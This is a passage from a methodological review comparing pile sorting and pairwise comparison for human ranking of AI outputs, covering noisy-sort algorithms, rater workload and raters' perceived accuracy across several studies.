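The most obvious remedy is to repeat each judgement. If a rater is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of getting all 17 judgements right is 0.9¹⁷, or 17%. Judging each pair three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to 2.8% and raises the chance of a perfect sort to 62%. But this takes 51 judgements, nearly twice as many as comparing every pair once.

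Repeating a comparison also works only if the mistakes are independent, and a rater who remembers their first choice will probably make it again. Repetition makes more sense when different people judge the same pair.

Repeating only the close comparisons saves some of this work. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) describes a merge sort that repeats each comparison until the winner is nearly certain. *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024) applies this approach to crowdsourced preference tests, using a statistical test to decide when a pair has enough judgements. Pairs with a clear difference need few judgements, which leaves more for the close ones.

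*Just Sort It!* (2015) proposes running a whole sort several times. It uses Quicksort, which picks one item, divides the rest into those above and below it, and repeats this within each group. When the budget runs out, the researcher discards the sorted lists but keeps all the judgements and fits a single ranking to them. An early mistake is then only one of many judgements that determine an item's position. In tests on synthetic and real data, this method did about as well as more complicated ways of choosing pairs and needed far less computing.

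#### Keeping several orders in play

Bayesian sorting treats each judgement as evidence that could be wrong. *Monte Carlo Sort for unreliable human comparisons* (Smith, 2016) describes an algorithm that starts with many possible orders and makes those that conflict with a judgement less likely, without ruling them out. The rater next judges the pair whose order is least certain under these likelihoods.

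With three answers and a rater who is right 90% of the time, the probabilities change as follows:

| Order | A beats B | Then B beats C | Then A beats C | Or C beats A instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 30% | 69% | 80% | 30% |
| ACB | 30% | 8% | 9% | 3% |
| CAB | 30% | 8% | 1% | 30% |
| BAC | 3% | 8% | 9% | 3% |
| BCA | 3% | 8% | 1% | 30% |
| CBA | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 3% |

An ordinary sort of A, B and C stops after two judgements if A beats B and B beats C, but the order ABC is then only 69% likely to be right. If the rater also compares A with C, a win for A raises this to 80%. A win for C creates a circular triad and leaves three orders equally likely, so the rater needs to judge more pairs.

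Smith estimates that the number of judgements still grows only in proportion to n log n when some are wrong. But the method assumes the same error rate for every pair, which is unrealistic, since B against C is much harder to judge than A against H. *Fullrank* (Niederman, 2025), a free command-line tool, uses a model in which the chance of an error depends on how far apart the two items are. The user can stop judging once the ranking is certain enough, and can also see how likely each item is to be the best, which would be useful to a developer who only needs to choose one output.

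Neither source tests the method on human raters. The probabilities also depend on mistakes being random, so a rater with a consistent bias would lead the program to assign a higher probability to the wrong order.

#### Do the remedies work in simulations?

In *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, Webb and Picinali (2025) compared six ways of choosing pairs for listening tests. They simulated sets of 8, 16 and 32 sounds, with random differences in how listeners heard them, then reversed between 10% and 40% of the results. They repeated each simulation 100 times.

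Their own method, Sort-MST, gave the most accurate rankings across the conditions they tested. After each round, it updates the Elo scores and chooses pairs with similar scores that link all the items together without forming a loop, so eight sounds would need seven pairs per round. Choosing pairs this way prevents a few items from taking up most of the comparisons. Unlike merge sort, Sort-MST never treats an order as final, so later rounds can correct an early mistake.

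Hybrid-MST, a Bayesian method, was better at estimating how far apart the sounds were, but Sort-MST could outperform it when judgements were very noisy. Webb and Picinali suggest that noisy results lead the Bayesian method to choose less informative pairs. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairs, and sometimes worse. These results depend on the simulated mistakes resembling real ones. Webb and Picinali still plan to test the methods with listeners.

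Showing more than two items at a time may also help. *Adaptive comparison matrix* (Motoyoshi, 2020) describes a method in which an observer picks the strongest of several images, that image disappears, and the observer then picks the strongest of the rest. Choosing one image from four settles three pairs. In simulations with 100 items, showing four or more at a time needed about a third as many responses as showing pairs. With eight at a time, choosing the sets at random took about five times as many trials as choosing them adaptively. The simulations ignore the time it takes to look at more items, which would be much longer for 300-word answers than for images.

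### How quickly does a person's ranking settle?

A large survey offers a rare chance to compare some of a person's judgements with the full set. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026) asked 3,510 American professors to choose journals and conferences where they would like to publish, then compare them in pairs. The average list had 13 to 18 entries, depending on the field. Respondents made 46 comparisons on average, while a list of 15 has 105 possible pairs.

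The program chose pairs in three rounds. It paired the entries at random, then matched winners with winners and losers with losers, and finally paired any entry that had fewer than three comparisons with another of similar rank. This procedure is simpler than merge sort, and it lets respondents contradict themselves. Respondents could stop once every entry had three comparisons, which takes at least 23 comparisons for a list of 15.

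About 300 people carried on until they had judged every pair. For each person, Van Buskirk and colleagues calculated a ranking from the first part of the judgements and checked how closely it matched the ranking from all the judgements. They did the same with the judgements in random order. Rankings settled sooner when the program chose the pairs than when the order was random, and they better predicted the remaining judgements.

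The result supports choosing pairs adaptively when someone doesn't have time to judge them all. But the adaptive ranking was compared with each person's own full ranking, so a bias that ran through all their judgements wouldn't be detected. In addition, the people who finished had volunteered for the extra work, and may have had shorter lists or clearer preferences than the rest.

Across the survey, only 3.3% of comparisons conflicted with the respondent's own ranking, and more than half of respondents had no conflicts. Conflicts tended to involve entries lower on the list, where preferences were probably weaker. Raters of AI outputs may be less consistent, because they have to form their opinions during the task.

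## Which method do raters find easier?

Choosing between two outputs is easier than placing one in a pile, but judging every pair takes many more decisions, so pairwise comparison may still be more tiring. Nobody seems to have had raters rank the same AI outputs both ways and then asked them which method was easier. The closest evidence comes from studies of robot videos, surveys and animated gestures, and from two studies of the interfaces people use to judge texts.

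### One decision and a whole session

A pairwise rater has to keep only two answers in mind. After choosing one, they can forget both and answer the same simple question about the next pair. They can also stop after any pair and carry on the next day.

Raters have more to keep track of when sorting than when comparing pairs. By the eighth answer, they need to remember roughly what the first seven said and what kind of answer each pile holds. They may also have to move answers they have already placed. After a long break, they would probably have to reread some answers before going on.

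Most of the pairwise raters in the study by Popp and colleagues found the repetition tedious or exhausting. Pairwise raters see the same answers repeatedly, and their only sign of progress is the number of pairs left. By contrast, raters who sort can stop once the piles look right.

### How researchers measure effort

A widely used tool is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the person thinks they did, on which a worse performance raises the score. In the weighted version, the person also goes through all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that added more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight, and

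workload = sum of (weight × score) / 15

Suppose a rater scores mental demand at 70 and picks it five times, effort at 60 (picked four times), time pressure at 40 (three times), frustration at 30 (twice), performance at 20 (once) and physical demand at 5 (never). Multiplying each score by its number of picks and adding the results gives 790. Dividing that by the 15 picks gives a workload of about 53 out of 100.

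This score covers a whole session, so it can't show whether a rater got tired from hard decisions or from many easy ones. Researchers can also track pupil size or heart activity, but *Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the equipment is costly and sensitive to outside conditions, and that participants often have to wear it.

Asking people which method they prefer is simpler, but they may be too polite. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six in-house annotators at Google a new screen for judging machine-written summaries. When an annotator selected a word, the screen highlighted it everywhere in the article and the summaries. All six called this feature useful, but according to the logs, one had never used it and another had selected 509 words. Gooding and colleagues suggest that the annotators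 may have felt they had to praise the new tool to keep their jobs.

Raters' behaviour can be better evidence than their questionnaire answers. If a method is tiring, more people should give up, provided they are free to leave. Dropout also distorts the questionnaires, because the people who finish are the most patient. In the survey of professors by Van Buskirk and colleagues, respondents could stop early, and fewer than one in ten judged every pair.

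Skimming also has signs, such as very fast answers, a run of middle ratings or failed attention checks, which are instructions planted in the task to test whether people are following it. Speed is the hardest sign to interpret because people also get faster with practice, as they may have done in Karlsson and colleagues' phone-feature study.

### Comparing groups of robot videos

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) had people compare examples of the same kind of AI behaviour, both two at a time and in larger groups. Ten experts, each with at least a year's experience of training AI systems through rewards, taught a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. They watched short clips of its attempts and indicated which were better. After each round of feedback, the system retrained the robot and produced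 new clips.

The pairwise screen showed two clips and three buttons, for left, right and no preference. The groupwise screen was much more elaborate. One half held a circular chart of all the clips, which a program had already clustered by similarity of movement. Experts clicked an inner segment to select one clip, or an outer segment to select a whole cluster. The other half showed the two groups they had selected, and they chose the better one. Before choosing, they could remove clips that didn't fit or move them to the other group. Grey lines across the chart marked suggested next comparisons, and coloured lines marked those already made.

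The expert worked with two temporary groups at a time and never arranged the whole set from best to worst, so this wasn't pile sorting. As in pile sorting, though, the expert had an overview of all the items and could rearrange the groups.

Everyone used both screens, in varying order, after half an hour of training. They rated the pairwise screen easier to use, and the groupwise screen more efficient and more useful. One expert found the pairwise screen efficient because it had only three options, and another said the groupwise screen "needs several rounds to get used to". The expert with the highest score in the study said they could make more comparisons at once with groups, but found pairs "less cognitively demanding".

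| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences recorded in 21 minutes | – | 86.7% more than with pairs |
| Preferences that contradicted the robot's true score | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

The reward in the last row measures how well the robot moved after training, not how accurately people ranked the clips. The groupwise screen led to the better-moving robot in seven of the ten sessions, but Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance with so few participants.

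The first row also needs careful reading, because the experts may have made fewer decisions with groups even though they supplied more data. When an expert preferred a group of five clips to a group of three, the program recorded five preferences, enough for every clip to appear in at least one.

The study also left out the main burden of exhaustive comparison, which is having to judge every pair before stopping. Each session consisted of seven three-minute rounds, whichever screen the expert was using. The experts might not have found pairs easier if they'd had a fixed set to finish.

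### Grouping options before voting

Sorting items into rough groups first might make later decisions easier. Cheng and colleagues tested this with a survey about which social causes need more support. Respondents had a budget of credits to spend on votes for or against each cause. The number of credits needed was the square of the number of votes, so one vote took one credit and three votes took nine. Such a survey is hard work because giving more credits to one cause usually means taking some from another.

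Half the respondents voted on a plain list of causes. The other half first saw the causes one at a time and put each under "Lean Positive", "Lean Neutral" or "Lean Negative", or skipped it. They then voted with the causes arranged in those groups, and could still drag them. The list held either 6 or 24 causes, and ten people took part in each of the four combinations of method and list length.

| | Mean workload (NASA-TLX) | Mean time |
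|---|---|---|
| 6 causes, plain list | 43.2 | 2.3 minutes |
| 6 causes, grouped first | 35.4 | 3.0 minutes |
| 24 causes, plain list | 34.6 | 7.5 minutes |
| 24 causes, grouped first | 42.0 | 11.9 minutes |

Grouping seems to have lowered the workload for 6 causes and raised it for 24, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Scores within each combination had a standard deviation of about 18, so with ten people in each, a gap of 8 points is only about one standard error.

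Oddly, people with the long plain list reported the lowest workload of all. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some of them coped by settling for answers that were good enough. That can't be the whole explanation, because five of the ten described doing something like this, compared with six of the ten with the short plain list, the group that reported the highest workload.

The difference in time was clearer. People who grouped first took about 6 seconds longer per cause with the short list and about 7 seconds longer with the long one, and both differences were statistically significant.

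The interviews suggest that grouping also changed the kind of effort people made. With 24 causes, eight of the ten people who used the plain list attributed their effort to practical matters, such as rereading causes, adjusting votes and staying within the budget, compared with two of the ten who grouped the causes first. Nine of the ten who grouped first talked about weighing many causes together or considering their wider effects, compared with three of the plain-list users. These counts are rough because one researcher coded all the interviews, but the click logs are consistent with them. Both groups changed their votes about 39 times per person, but those with the plain list moved much further up and down it between changes.

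The grouping step resembles the first pass of pile sorting. Judging from the logs, it could help raters by putting similar answers next to each other, so they spend less time searching when a decision is close. Eleven of the 20 people who grouped first felt good about their final answers, compared with six of the 20 who didn't group first.

This is only suggestive for AI outputs. Nobody in the study judged pairs, and grouping was an extra step before voting, whereas pile sorting is mostly grouping. The causes also came with short descriptions, and all 24 fitted on a 32-inch upright monitor, but eight long answers wouldn't fit on a laptop screen.

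### Preferences depend on what people tried first

In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021) asked participants whether they preferred pairwise comparison or rating on a scale. Participants watched clips of an animated figure whose gestures came from machine-learning models. They chose the more human-like clip in each of ten pairs, with ties allowed, and also rated clips from 1 to 5. Half did the comparisons first. Of the 130 people recruited, 100 passed the attention checks.

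Overall, 56% preferred pairs, which wasn't significantly different from an even split. But people who rated first significantly preferred pairs, while those who started with pairs had no reliable preference. This pattern would arise if people mildly preferred pairs and also tended to prefer whichever method they used last. A study of piles and pairs would therefore have to vary the order and report results for each order separately, or an effect of order could look like a difference between the methods.

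Pairwise comparison was also quicker, at 25 seconds a page compared with 31 for rating. Wolfert and Kucherenko note that people could play both clips at once in the pairwise task but not when rating, which may explain some of the difference. Text raters wouldn't save time this way, because they can't read two texts at once. Ten pairs are also too few for repetition to become a burden, so the study mostly shows how people feel about a single choice.

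### When the screen is the problem

Some of the effort that raters attribute to a method comes from the page layout. In the interface study that accompanied the work of Popp and colleagues, for example, scrolling came up in seven of the ten interviews with people who compared pairs or gave direct ratings. Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, trace this to the page design. The questions for these two methods ran down the page one after another, so the text soon disappeared from view. Best–worst scaling and yes/no criteria used a single compact grid of questions.

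Mertsiotaki and colleagues then redesigned the page for direct rating. They kept the text in view while the rater scrolled, put all the questions in one grid, halved the length of the page and made the definitions of the criteria easier to find. Five new people tried it, and none complained that the texts were hard to see or read.

They also took longer. The paper reports an increase of 16 minutes, although its times for the individual pages add up to about 22 minutes before the redesign and 36 after it. Much of the extra time went into written comments, which grew from an average of 52 words per person to 177. Use of the middle rating fell from 59 to 33 out of 400 ratings. That could mean people were thinking harder about each text, but the redesign had also changed the labels on the scale. The longer sessions don't necessarily mean that people found the task more unpleasant.

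The researchers didn't redesign the pairwise page, so we don't know how much a better layout would have helped. It could have removed the scrolling, but each rater would still have had to judge 28 pairs.

In the Google pilot, annotators picked the best of five summaries on a screen they had used for six months, and ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked on a screen they had never used. Ranking took longer, and agreement on the best summary fell from an average kappa of 0.59 to 0.46, though agreement over the last 100 documents rose to 0.52. Gooding and colleagues think the ranking task was more demanding, but can't tell how much of the drop came from the task and how much from the unfamiliar screen.

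The new screen also recorded how often annotators changed their minds about the best summary, and this was related to how well they agreed. A pile-sorting tool could similarly log moves between piles to show where raters struggled, without having to ask them.

### Sorting and pairs in psychology and marketing

Psychologists compared the two approaches long before AI outputs existed. In the order of merit method, a person arranges a whole set from best to worst, which is like pile sorting with one item in each pile. *The Order of Merit Method and the Method of Paired Comparisons* describes an early experiment in which people used both methods a month apart. The two were equally efficient on all but one of the measures, but the experimenter judged the order of merit method far better for convenience, labour and time. The participants may not have agreed.

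A later marketing study, *The effects of alternative methods of collecting similarity data for multidimensional scaling* (Bijmolt and Wedel, 1995), compared sorting with pairwise judgements on time, fatigue and boredom. Multidimensional scaling draws a map on which similar items lie close together, so raters in such studies judge how alike two products are, not which is better. Later research cites the study to support the view that judging every pair in a large set causes fatigue and boredom.

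Sorting by similarity differs from sorting by quality. The piles have no order, so the rater never has to decide which is best or move everything down when a better item turns up. Judging the similarity of a pair also differs from picking a winner, because the rater usually has to put a number on how alike the two items are. Raters judging quality probably also tire of seeing the same items repeatedly, but the difference between the methods may not be the same size.

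Other research on similarity judgements suggests that the easier task can produce poorer data. In *A comparison of the Spatial Arrangement Method and the Total-Set Pairwise Rating* (2020), people either arranged items on a screen so that the distances between them reflected how different they were, or rated every pair on a scale. Arranging took significantly less time but gave less reliable data. *Card Sorting Data Collection Methodology* describes a similar trade-off, in which sorting cards is quicker than judging pairs but typically records only whether two items were put in the same pile.

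### How the balance shifts with the number and length of outputs

Every output adds one placement to a sort, but it adds a comparison with each of the existing outputs to the pairwise task. If placing an output takes as much effort as judging e pairs, sorting takes less effort in total when

e < (n−1)/2

| Outputs | Sorting is easier overall if a placement takes less effort than |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 pairs |
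| 8 | 3.5 pairs |
| 16 | 7.5 pairs |
| 30 | 14.5 pairs |

Nobody has measured e for AI outputs, but we can make a rough guess. With four piles, a rater who first decides whether an output belongs in the upper or lower half, and then chooses between two piles, makes about two comparisons per output. Sorting would then be easier for six or more outputs. A careful rater who checks each output against one from every pile makes four comparisons per output, so sorting would be easier only for ten or more. We have eight outputs, which is between these thresholds, so raters could reasonably disagree about which method is easier.

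The calculation leaves out the extra work of revising a sort and of any ordering within the piles. It also leaves out boredom, which makes judging pairs more work. Placing an item also gets harder as the set grows. MeasuringU's *How Hard Is It to Rank Items in Surveys?* describes ranking four or five items as easy and ranking 10, 20 or 30 as much more demanding. Sorting into piles reduces this difficulty because the rater doesn't need an exact position for every item. Wolfert and Kucherenko consider comparing every possible pair unwieldy once there are four or more conditions.

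Sorting suits short or visual outputs, because a rater can take in 16 images at a glance and move them around with little effort. Long texts are harder to sort because the rater has to compare them mostly from memory. Eight reports of 3,000 words take well over an hour to read, and by the end the rater may remember little of the first one. In pairwise comparison, the rater reads only two reports before making a choice, but rereading reports for later pairs could take hours.

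Pairwise comparison is probably easier for three or four long reports, because it takes only three or six decisions and each involves just two texts. Sorting is almost certainly easier for 30 short captions, because comparing every pair would take 435 decisions. A large set of long reports is hard with either method, because raters can't remember all the reports while sorting or get through all the pairs.

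## When do raters misjudge their own accuracy?

Raters can feel sure of a poor ranking or doubt a good one, so their opinions may not show which method is more accurate, though they are easier to collect than a reference ranking. Nobody seems to have measured how well people judge their own accuracy when they have both sorted AI outputs and compared every pair, so most of the evidence comes from judgements of paintings, robot videos and exam papers.

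### What raters mean by "better"

A rater who says that one method was better may mean that they liked it, found it easy, felt confident while making the decisions, or believe that the finished ranking is correct. Only the last of these is perceived accuracy. The four often go together, but someone might enjoy dragging answers into piles while suspecting that the middle of the ranking is wrong, or hate judging 28 pairs and still trust the result. Gill and Bramley point out in *How accurate are examiners’ judgments of script quality?* (2008) that an examiner can find an exam paper hard to grade but feel confident about the grade.

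In *Judges’ views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*, Walland (2022) asked 15 examiners about two methods of judging school English essays. Each examiner compared 100 pairs of essays and ranked eight packs of ten from best to worst, which is like pile sorting with one essay in each pile. Most were fairly or very confident in the quality of both methods’ results, and pairwise comparison had the larger share of positive answers. But they were less sure that teachers, parents and others would be satisfied with the results of pairwise comparison than with those of ranking packs.

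Many participants were reassured that, with both methods, several examiners judge each essay and a program combines their decisions. This part of their confidence had little to do with their own accuracy. A person who ranks eight answers alone has no other judges to rely on. The study collected opinions, so it can't show whether the participants' confidence was justified.

### Measuring the gap

To measure perceived accuracy, a researcher can ask for a number: "How many of the 28 pairs do you think your final ranking has in the right order?" The gap is then

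gap = estimated share of correct pairs − measured share of correct pairs

A rater with a positive gap is overconfident, and one with a negative gap is underconfident. Researchers can't calculate the gap from a scale that runs from "not confident" to "very confident", because a 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to a known share of correct pairs.

Raters have to be asked how accurate their final ranking is, because they can judge their individual choices correctly and still be wrong about the result. Suppose a rater sorts our eight answers. They misread F, put it at the top and never check it again, then arrange the other seven correctly. The finished list looks sensible, so they estimate that 95% of the pairs are in the right order. But F sits above five better answers, so only 23 of the 28 pairs, or about 82%, are.

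When judging all the pairs, the same rater doesn't trust their choices on the seven pairs of neighbours (A–B, B–C and so on), because the outputs are so close. They estimate that only the other 21 choices, or 75%, are right. They did get all seven wrong, so their estimate is exactly right for the choices, but it is too low for the final ranking. Counting wins puts five of the seven pairs in the right order and leaves the other two tied. The ranking therefore has 26 pairs in the right order and two ties, which the table counts as wrong.

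| | Sorted into a full order | All 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's estimate | 95% | 75% |
| Measured share of correct pairs | 82% | 93% |
| Gap | +13 points | −18 points |

The rater believes that sorting was more accurate by 20 percentage points, when the pairwise ranking was more accurate by 11.

The gap describes only the overall level of confidence. Researchers can also check whether raters are more accurate on the choices they feel sure about. Suppose a rater marks 20 choices as sure and gets 18 right (90%), and marks eight as unsure and gets five right (63%). Those marks would help a researcher decide which pairs to show to another person, even if the rater greatly overestimated their overall accuracy.

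### People who chose between their own rankings

In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini had 600 crowdworkers judge ten popular paintings in three ways. The workers compared all 45 pairs with no ties allowed, rated each painting from 1 to 5 stars, and gave each one any positive whole number (magnitude estimation). A hundred workers followed each of the six possible orders of the methods.

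A program then built a ranking from each set of answers, using win counts for the pairwise comparisons. Each worker saw all three rankings, unlabeled and in random order, and rated how well each one reflected their preferences.

| | Mean rating out of 5 | Median rating | Times a worker preferred it to both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.30 | 5 | 243 |
| Stars | 3.89 | 4 | 107 |
| Magnitude estimation | 3.74 | 4 | 98 |

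The last column leaves out ties. Among workers with a clear favourite, 54% chose the pairwise ranking, well above the third expected by chance. Workers tended to favour the method they used last, which Checco and Demartini call a memory bias. But pairwise comparison got the most votes in all six orders, so the order of the tasks doesn't explain its lead.

#### Is this perceived accuracy or a valid measurement?

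The workers were judging their own taste, which can't be checked against an outside reference, so their opinion counts for more than it would on a factual question. They also didn't know which method had produced each ranking, so a preference for one method was less likely to affect their votes. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the pairwise ranking was closest to what people wanted at the end of the session.

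But people's taste may change while they judge. Someone who has just made 45 comparisons among the same ten paintings may have preferences they didn't have at the start. If so, the last method used would gain votes because it recorded the worker's latest opinion, and its ranking would be more accurate at that moment. If workers instead voted for it because they recognised their most recent answers, the gain would be a bias. Asking them again a few days later could help separate the two explanations, because memory of particular answers should fade faster than a settled preference.

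The rankings also differed in how finely they separated the paintings. Ten paintings can't all get different scores on a five-star scale, so at least five pairs must tie. If the screen listed tied paintings one above the other, their order was arbitrary, which would make the star ranking look worse. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because magnitude estimation let workers give every painting a different number and still did no better than stars. Sorting into piles also produces ties, so it would have the same problem in such a test.

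The test is fair if a developer wants to know which of eight AI-written poems a person likes best. It works less well for our eight explanations of why the sky is blue, because a rater who believes a wrong explanation will prefer whichever ranking puts it first.

Researchers who teach robots from people's preferences face a similar difficulty, since the true preference exists only in the person's head. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with an extra question about the features of the robot's movement. The researchers built a model of each student's preferences from each set of answers, then had the student compare the movements that the two models recommended in ten new settings. This test still relies on the student's opinion, but the student can't simply recognise a ranking they made a few minutes earlier.

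### An easier method that taught a robot less

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, compared simple pairwise choices with a slider. The person watches two videos of a robot and moves the slider towards the better one, going further the more they prefer it. For a person who makes no mistakes, Wilde and colleagues assume that

slider position = (value of first video − value of second video) / (α × largest possible difference)

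with the position limited to between −1 and 1. The number α sets how big a difference has to be before the person pushes the slider all the way. If the largest possible difference is 10 points and α is 0.7, a difference of 3.5 points puts the slider halfway.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) reports two experiments with this slider, one with 18 people and one with 14. Participants taught a robot how they wanted it to serve a drink, including which drink to bring and how fast to move. The slider had 21 positions, while the simple comparison let participants choose one video, the other, or "about equal". The first experiment compared the two methods using random pairs of videos. In the second, a program selected the pairs predicted to be most informative.

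After ten questions of each kind, participants watched the movement the robot had learned and rated how well it matched their preferences. They also answered ten new slider questions, which Bıyık used to test how well each learned model predicted their answers.

| | Result in both experiments |
|---|---|
| How easy the questions were | Simple comparisons rated slightly easier |
| How well the questions let people express themselves | No significant difference |
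| How well the robot's final movement fitted their preferences | No significant difference |
| How well the model predicted new answers | Slider clearly better |

Participants' satisfaction with the final movement therefore didn't reflect a difference that showed up in the prediction test. Simulations of a driving task in the same thesis suggest why. When a program chose the most informative pairs, using the slider instead of simple comparisons raised the match between learned and true preferences from 0.77 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. But the driving improved only from 97% to 100% of the best possible score, so someone who watched only the driving would have seen little of the improvement. Similarly, a developer who checks only the top answer in a ranking can't tell whether the other seven are in the right order.

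The prediction test may have favoured the slider, because the new questions used a slider too. The test also measured how much a program learned, which depends on the amount of information in each answer as well as on the person's accuracy. The experiments show that ease is a poor guide to how useful a method is. But nobody asked the participants how accurate they thought they had been, so the experiments don't show that people believed the easier method was more accurate.

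The questions people find easier can also be the ones that give better results. In another of Bıyık's experiments, 15 people answered pairwise questions chosen by two programs, without knowing which program had chosen each question. They found one program's questions easier, and they also preferred the robot movements it had learned from their answers. The other program more often showed them two options they couldn't tell apart. The easier questions in this experiment had options that differed more clearly, whereas those in the drink experiments asked for less detail.

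### More consistent, but not clearly more confident

*FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) tested whether extra information helps people compare videos of a robot arm moving cans. Two groups of 21 people each judged 105 pairs, plus ten repeated pairs to check consistency. One group saw little more than the two videos. The other used the FARPLS system, which added shortcuts to key moments such as collisions, charts showing how unusual a movement was, and messages about the rater's consistency.

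| | Videos only | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs judged the same way | 79% | 89% |
| Total judging time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Confidence in their choices (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Mental challenge (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |

The two groups differed statistically significantly in consistency and time, but not in confidence or mental challenge. Lyu and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, since the less consistent group felt about as sure of its choices as the other group. In interviews, 14 of the 21 people who saw only the videos said they had overlooked the force of the robot's contact with objects, and 18 said they had overlooked its power use. Yet both groups gave almost the same neutral answer when asked whether they might have missed important details.

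This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it first appears. The FARPLS group was about half a point more confident, but with so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from slightly lower confidence to more than a point higher. The videos also don't show contact force or power use, so raters weren't necessarily careless to overlook them.

The study had no reference ranking either, so the 79% measures consistency, not accuracy. A rater who chooses correctly 88% of the time, with independent mistakes, would give the same answer on only about 79% of repeated pairs. The score of 4.81 out of 7 might therefore be too high, too low or about right for that group.

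### Examiners who could tell when they were right

The study by Gill and Bramley is more informative because it used papers' original marks and grades to check examiners' confidence against their accuracy. Five physics and five history examiners judged papers from A-levels, the exams that many students in England take at the end of school. The researchers removed the marks from the papers, and each examiner judged 90 pairs without seeing any paper twice. For each pair, they graded both papers, chose the better one, and said how confident they were in these decisions.

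Examiners were more accurate and more confident when choosing the better paper than when grading. In both subjects, higher confidence was significantly associated with higher accuracy for both grades and choices. However, grading is a form of rating, not pile sorting.

The original marks were also an imperfect reference, especially in history. Examiners agreed with the original order on 44% of history pairs that were two marks apart and 75% of those four marks apart, but on only 60% of those 12 marks apart. Gill and Bramley couldn't explain this pattern. Chance may account for some of it, since there were only 25 comparisons at 12 marks. Essay marks vary from one marker to another, so a confident examiner who disagreed with the original mark may sometimes have been right.

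The result suggests that raters of AI outputs could usefully mark the choices they're unsure about. It doesn't show whether they could tell which of two methods gave the better ranking, because the quality of a ranking also depends on how the method combines their choices.

### Why might a method feel more accurate than it is?

Raters may mistake ease for correctness. Within a single method, ease is probably a useful clue, since the easy choices are also the most likely to be right. It is less useful for comparing methods, because the accuracy of a ranking also depends on the number of decisions and how much damage each mistake does. Bıyık's slider experiments show that the easier method can perform worse, but it is still only a hypothesis that raters then believe it performed better.

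Raters may also take the time they spend as a sign of accuracy, and so trust exhaustive comparison because it takes so long. Some of Walland's examiners worried that they were judging too fast. One, who often decided after the first paragraph or two, went back to some of the pairs for a few more minutes and came to the same decisions. The evidence that extra time raises confidence is mixed at best. People using FARPLS spent 39% longer without being significantly more confident, and Walland's examiners had most confidence in pairwise comparison even though its speed worried some of them. A study could test the idea by adding a short delay to every screen for half the raters. If the delay raised their estimates of their own accuracy without making them more accurate, that would show that the extra time itself makes raters more confident.

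Sorters see the finished order, which may also affect their confidence. A tidy list could make them more confident because it looks deliberate, or less confident because they notice a mistake. None of these studies separates the two effects, so this is also a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by showing half the pairwise raters their final ranking before asking how accurate they think it is.

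Finally, raters may mistake consistency for accuracy, because a steady bias doesn't make their judgements contradict each other. FARPLS comes closest to testing this. It showed people praise when they judged a repeated pair the same way and suggested a rest when they didn't. But it also gave them more information about the videos, so we can't isolate the effect of the messages. A cleaner test would be to tell a random half of pairwise raters how many circular triads their choices contained. If those with few circular triads then raised their estimates of their own accuracy by more than their actual accuracy justified, that would support this explanation.

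### Asking raters about accuracy without misleading them

A study that asks raters to choose between their own rankings should hide which method produced each one. If one ranking contains groups of tied answers, the rater will recognise the piles even without labels. Asking raters to order the answers within each pile would solve this, although the researcher should record the extra time. It also helps to include a false ranking, made by swapping several pairs of answers in one of the rater's own. If raters choose it as often as the real ones, their choices are weak evidence about accuracy.

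In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, the last method gained votes even when the labels were hidden, so half the raters should start with each method. Each rater should estimate their accuracy straight after finishing a method, before they see the other ranking or any feedback. They should answer separate questions about how much they liked the method, how easy it was and how confident they felt.

Satisfaction should never stand in for accuracy, since in the slider experiments it missed a difference that the prediction test found.

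## Can sorting and pairwise comparison be combined?

A rater can combine the two methods by sorting the outputs roughly into piles, then comparing pairs only where the piles leave the order uncertain. Sorting settles the easy pairs with little effort and leaves the comparisons for outputs of similar quality. Cheng and colleagues' respondents began in a similar way, by grouping causes before voting. In EZ-Sort, a model does the rough ordering.

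### Thirty outputs in five piles

Suppose a rater correctly sorts 30 outputs into five piles of six, ordered from best to worst. This takes 30 placements. Each pile contains 15 pairs, so judging every pair within the piles takes 75 comparisons. The order of the piles determines which output is better in the other 360 of the 435 pairs.

With n outputs in equal piles of m, the number of pairs within piles is

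n(m − 1)/2

so smaller piles mean fewer comparisons:

| Piles | Pairs within piles | Pairs including a check at each boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 piles of 10 | 135 | 143 |
| 5 piles of 6 | 75 | 91 |
| 6 piles of 5 | 60 | 80 |
| 10 piles of 3 | 30 | 66 |

The last column adds the boundary check described below. Ten piles need the fewest comparisons, but placing an output in one of ten piles is harder than placing it in one of five. Uneven piles also reduce the saving. A cautious rater who makes piles of 3, 6, 12, 6 and 3 has 102 pairs to judge, instead of the 75 from five equal piles.

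The remaining comparisons are harder than average because the outputs are closer in rank. Two outputs in the same pile of six are 2.3 places apart on average, while two outputs from the whole set are 10.3 places apart. A third of the pairs within piles are neighbours, compared with 7% of all 435 pairs. The rater will probably spend longer on each pair and make more mistakes than in exhaustive comparison.

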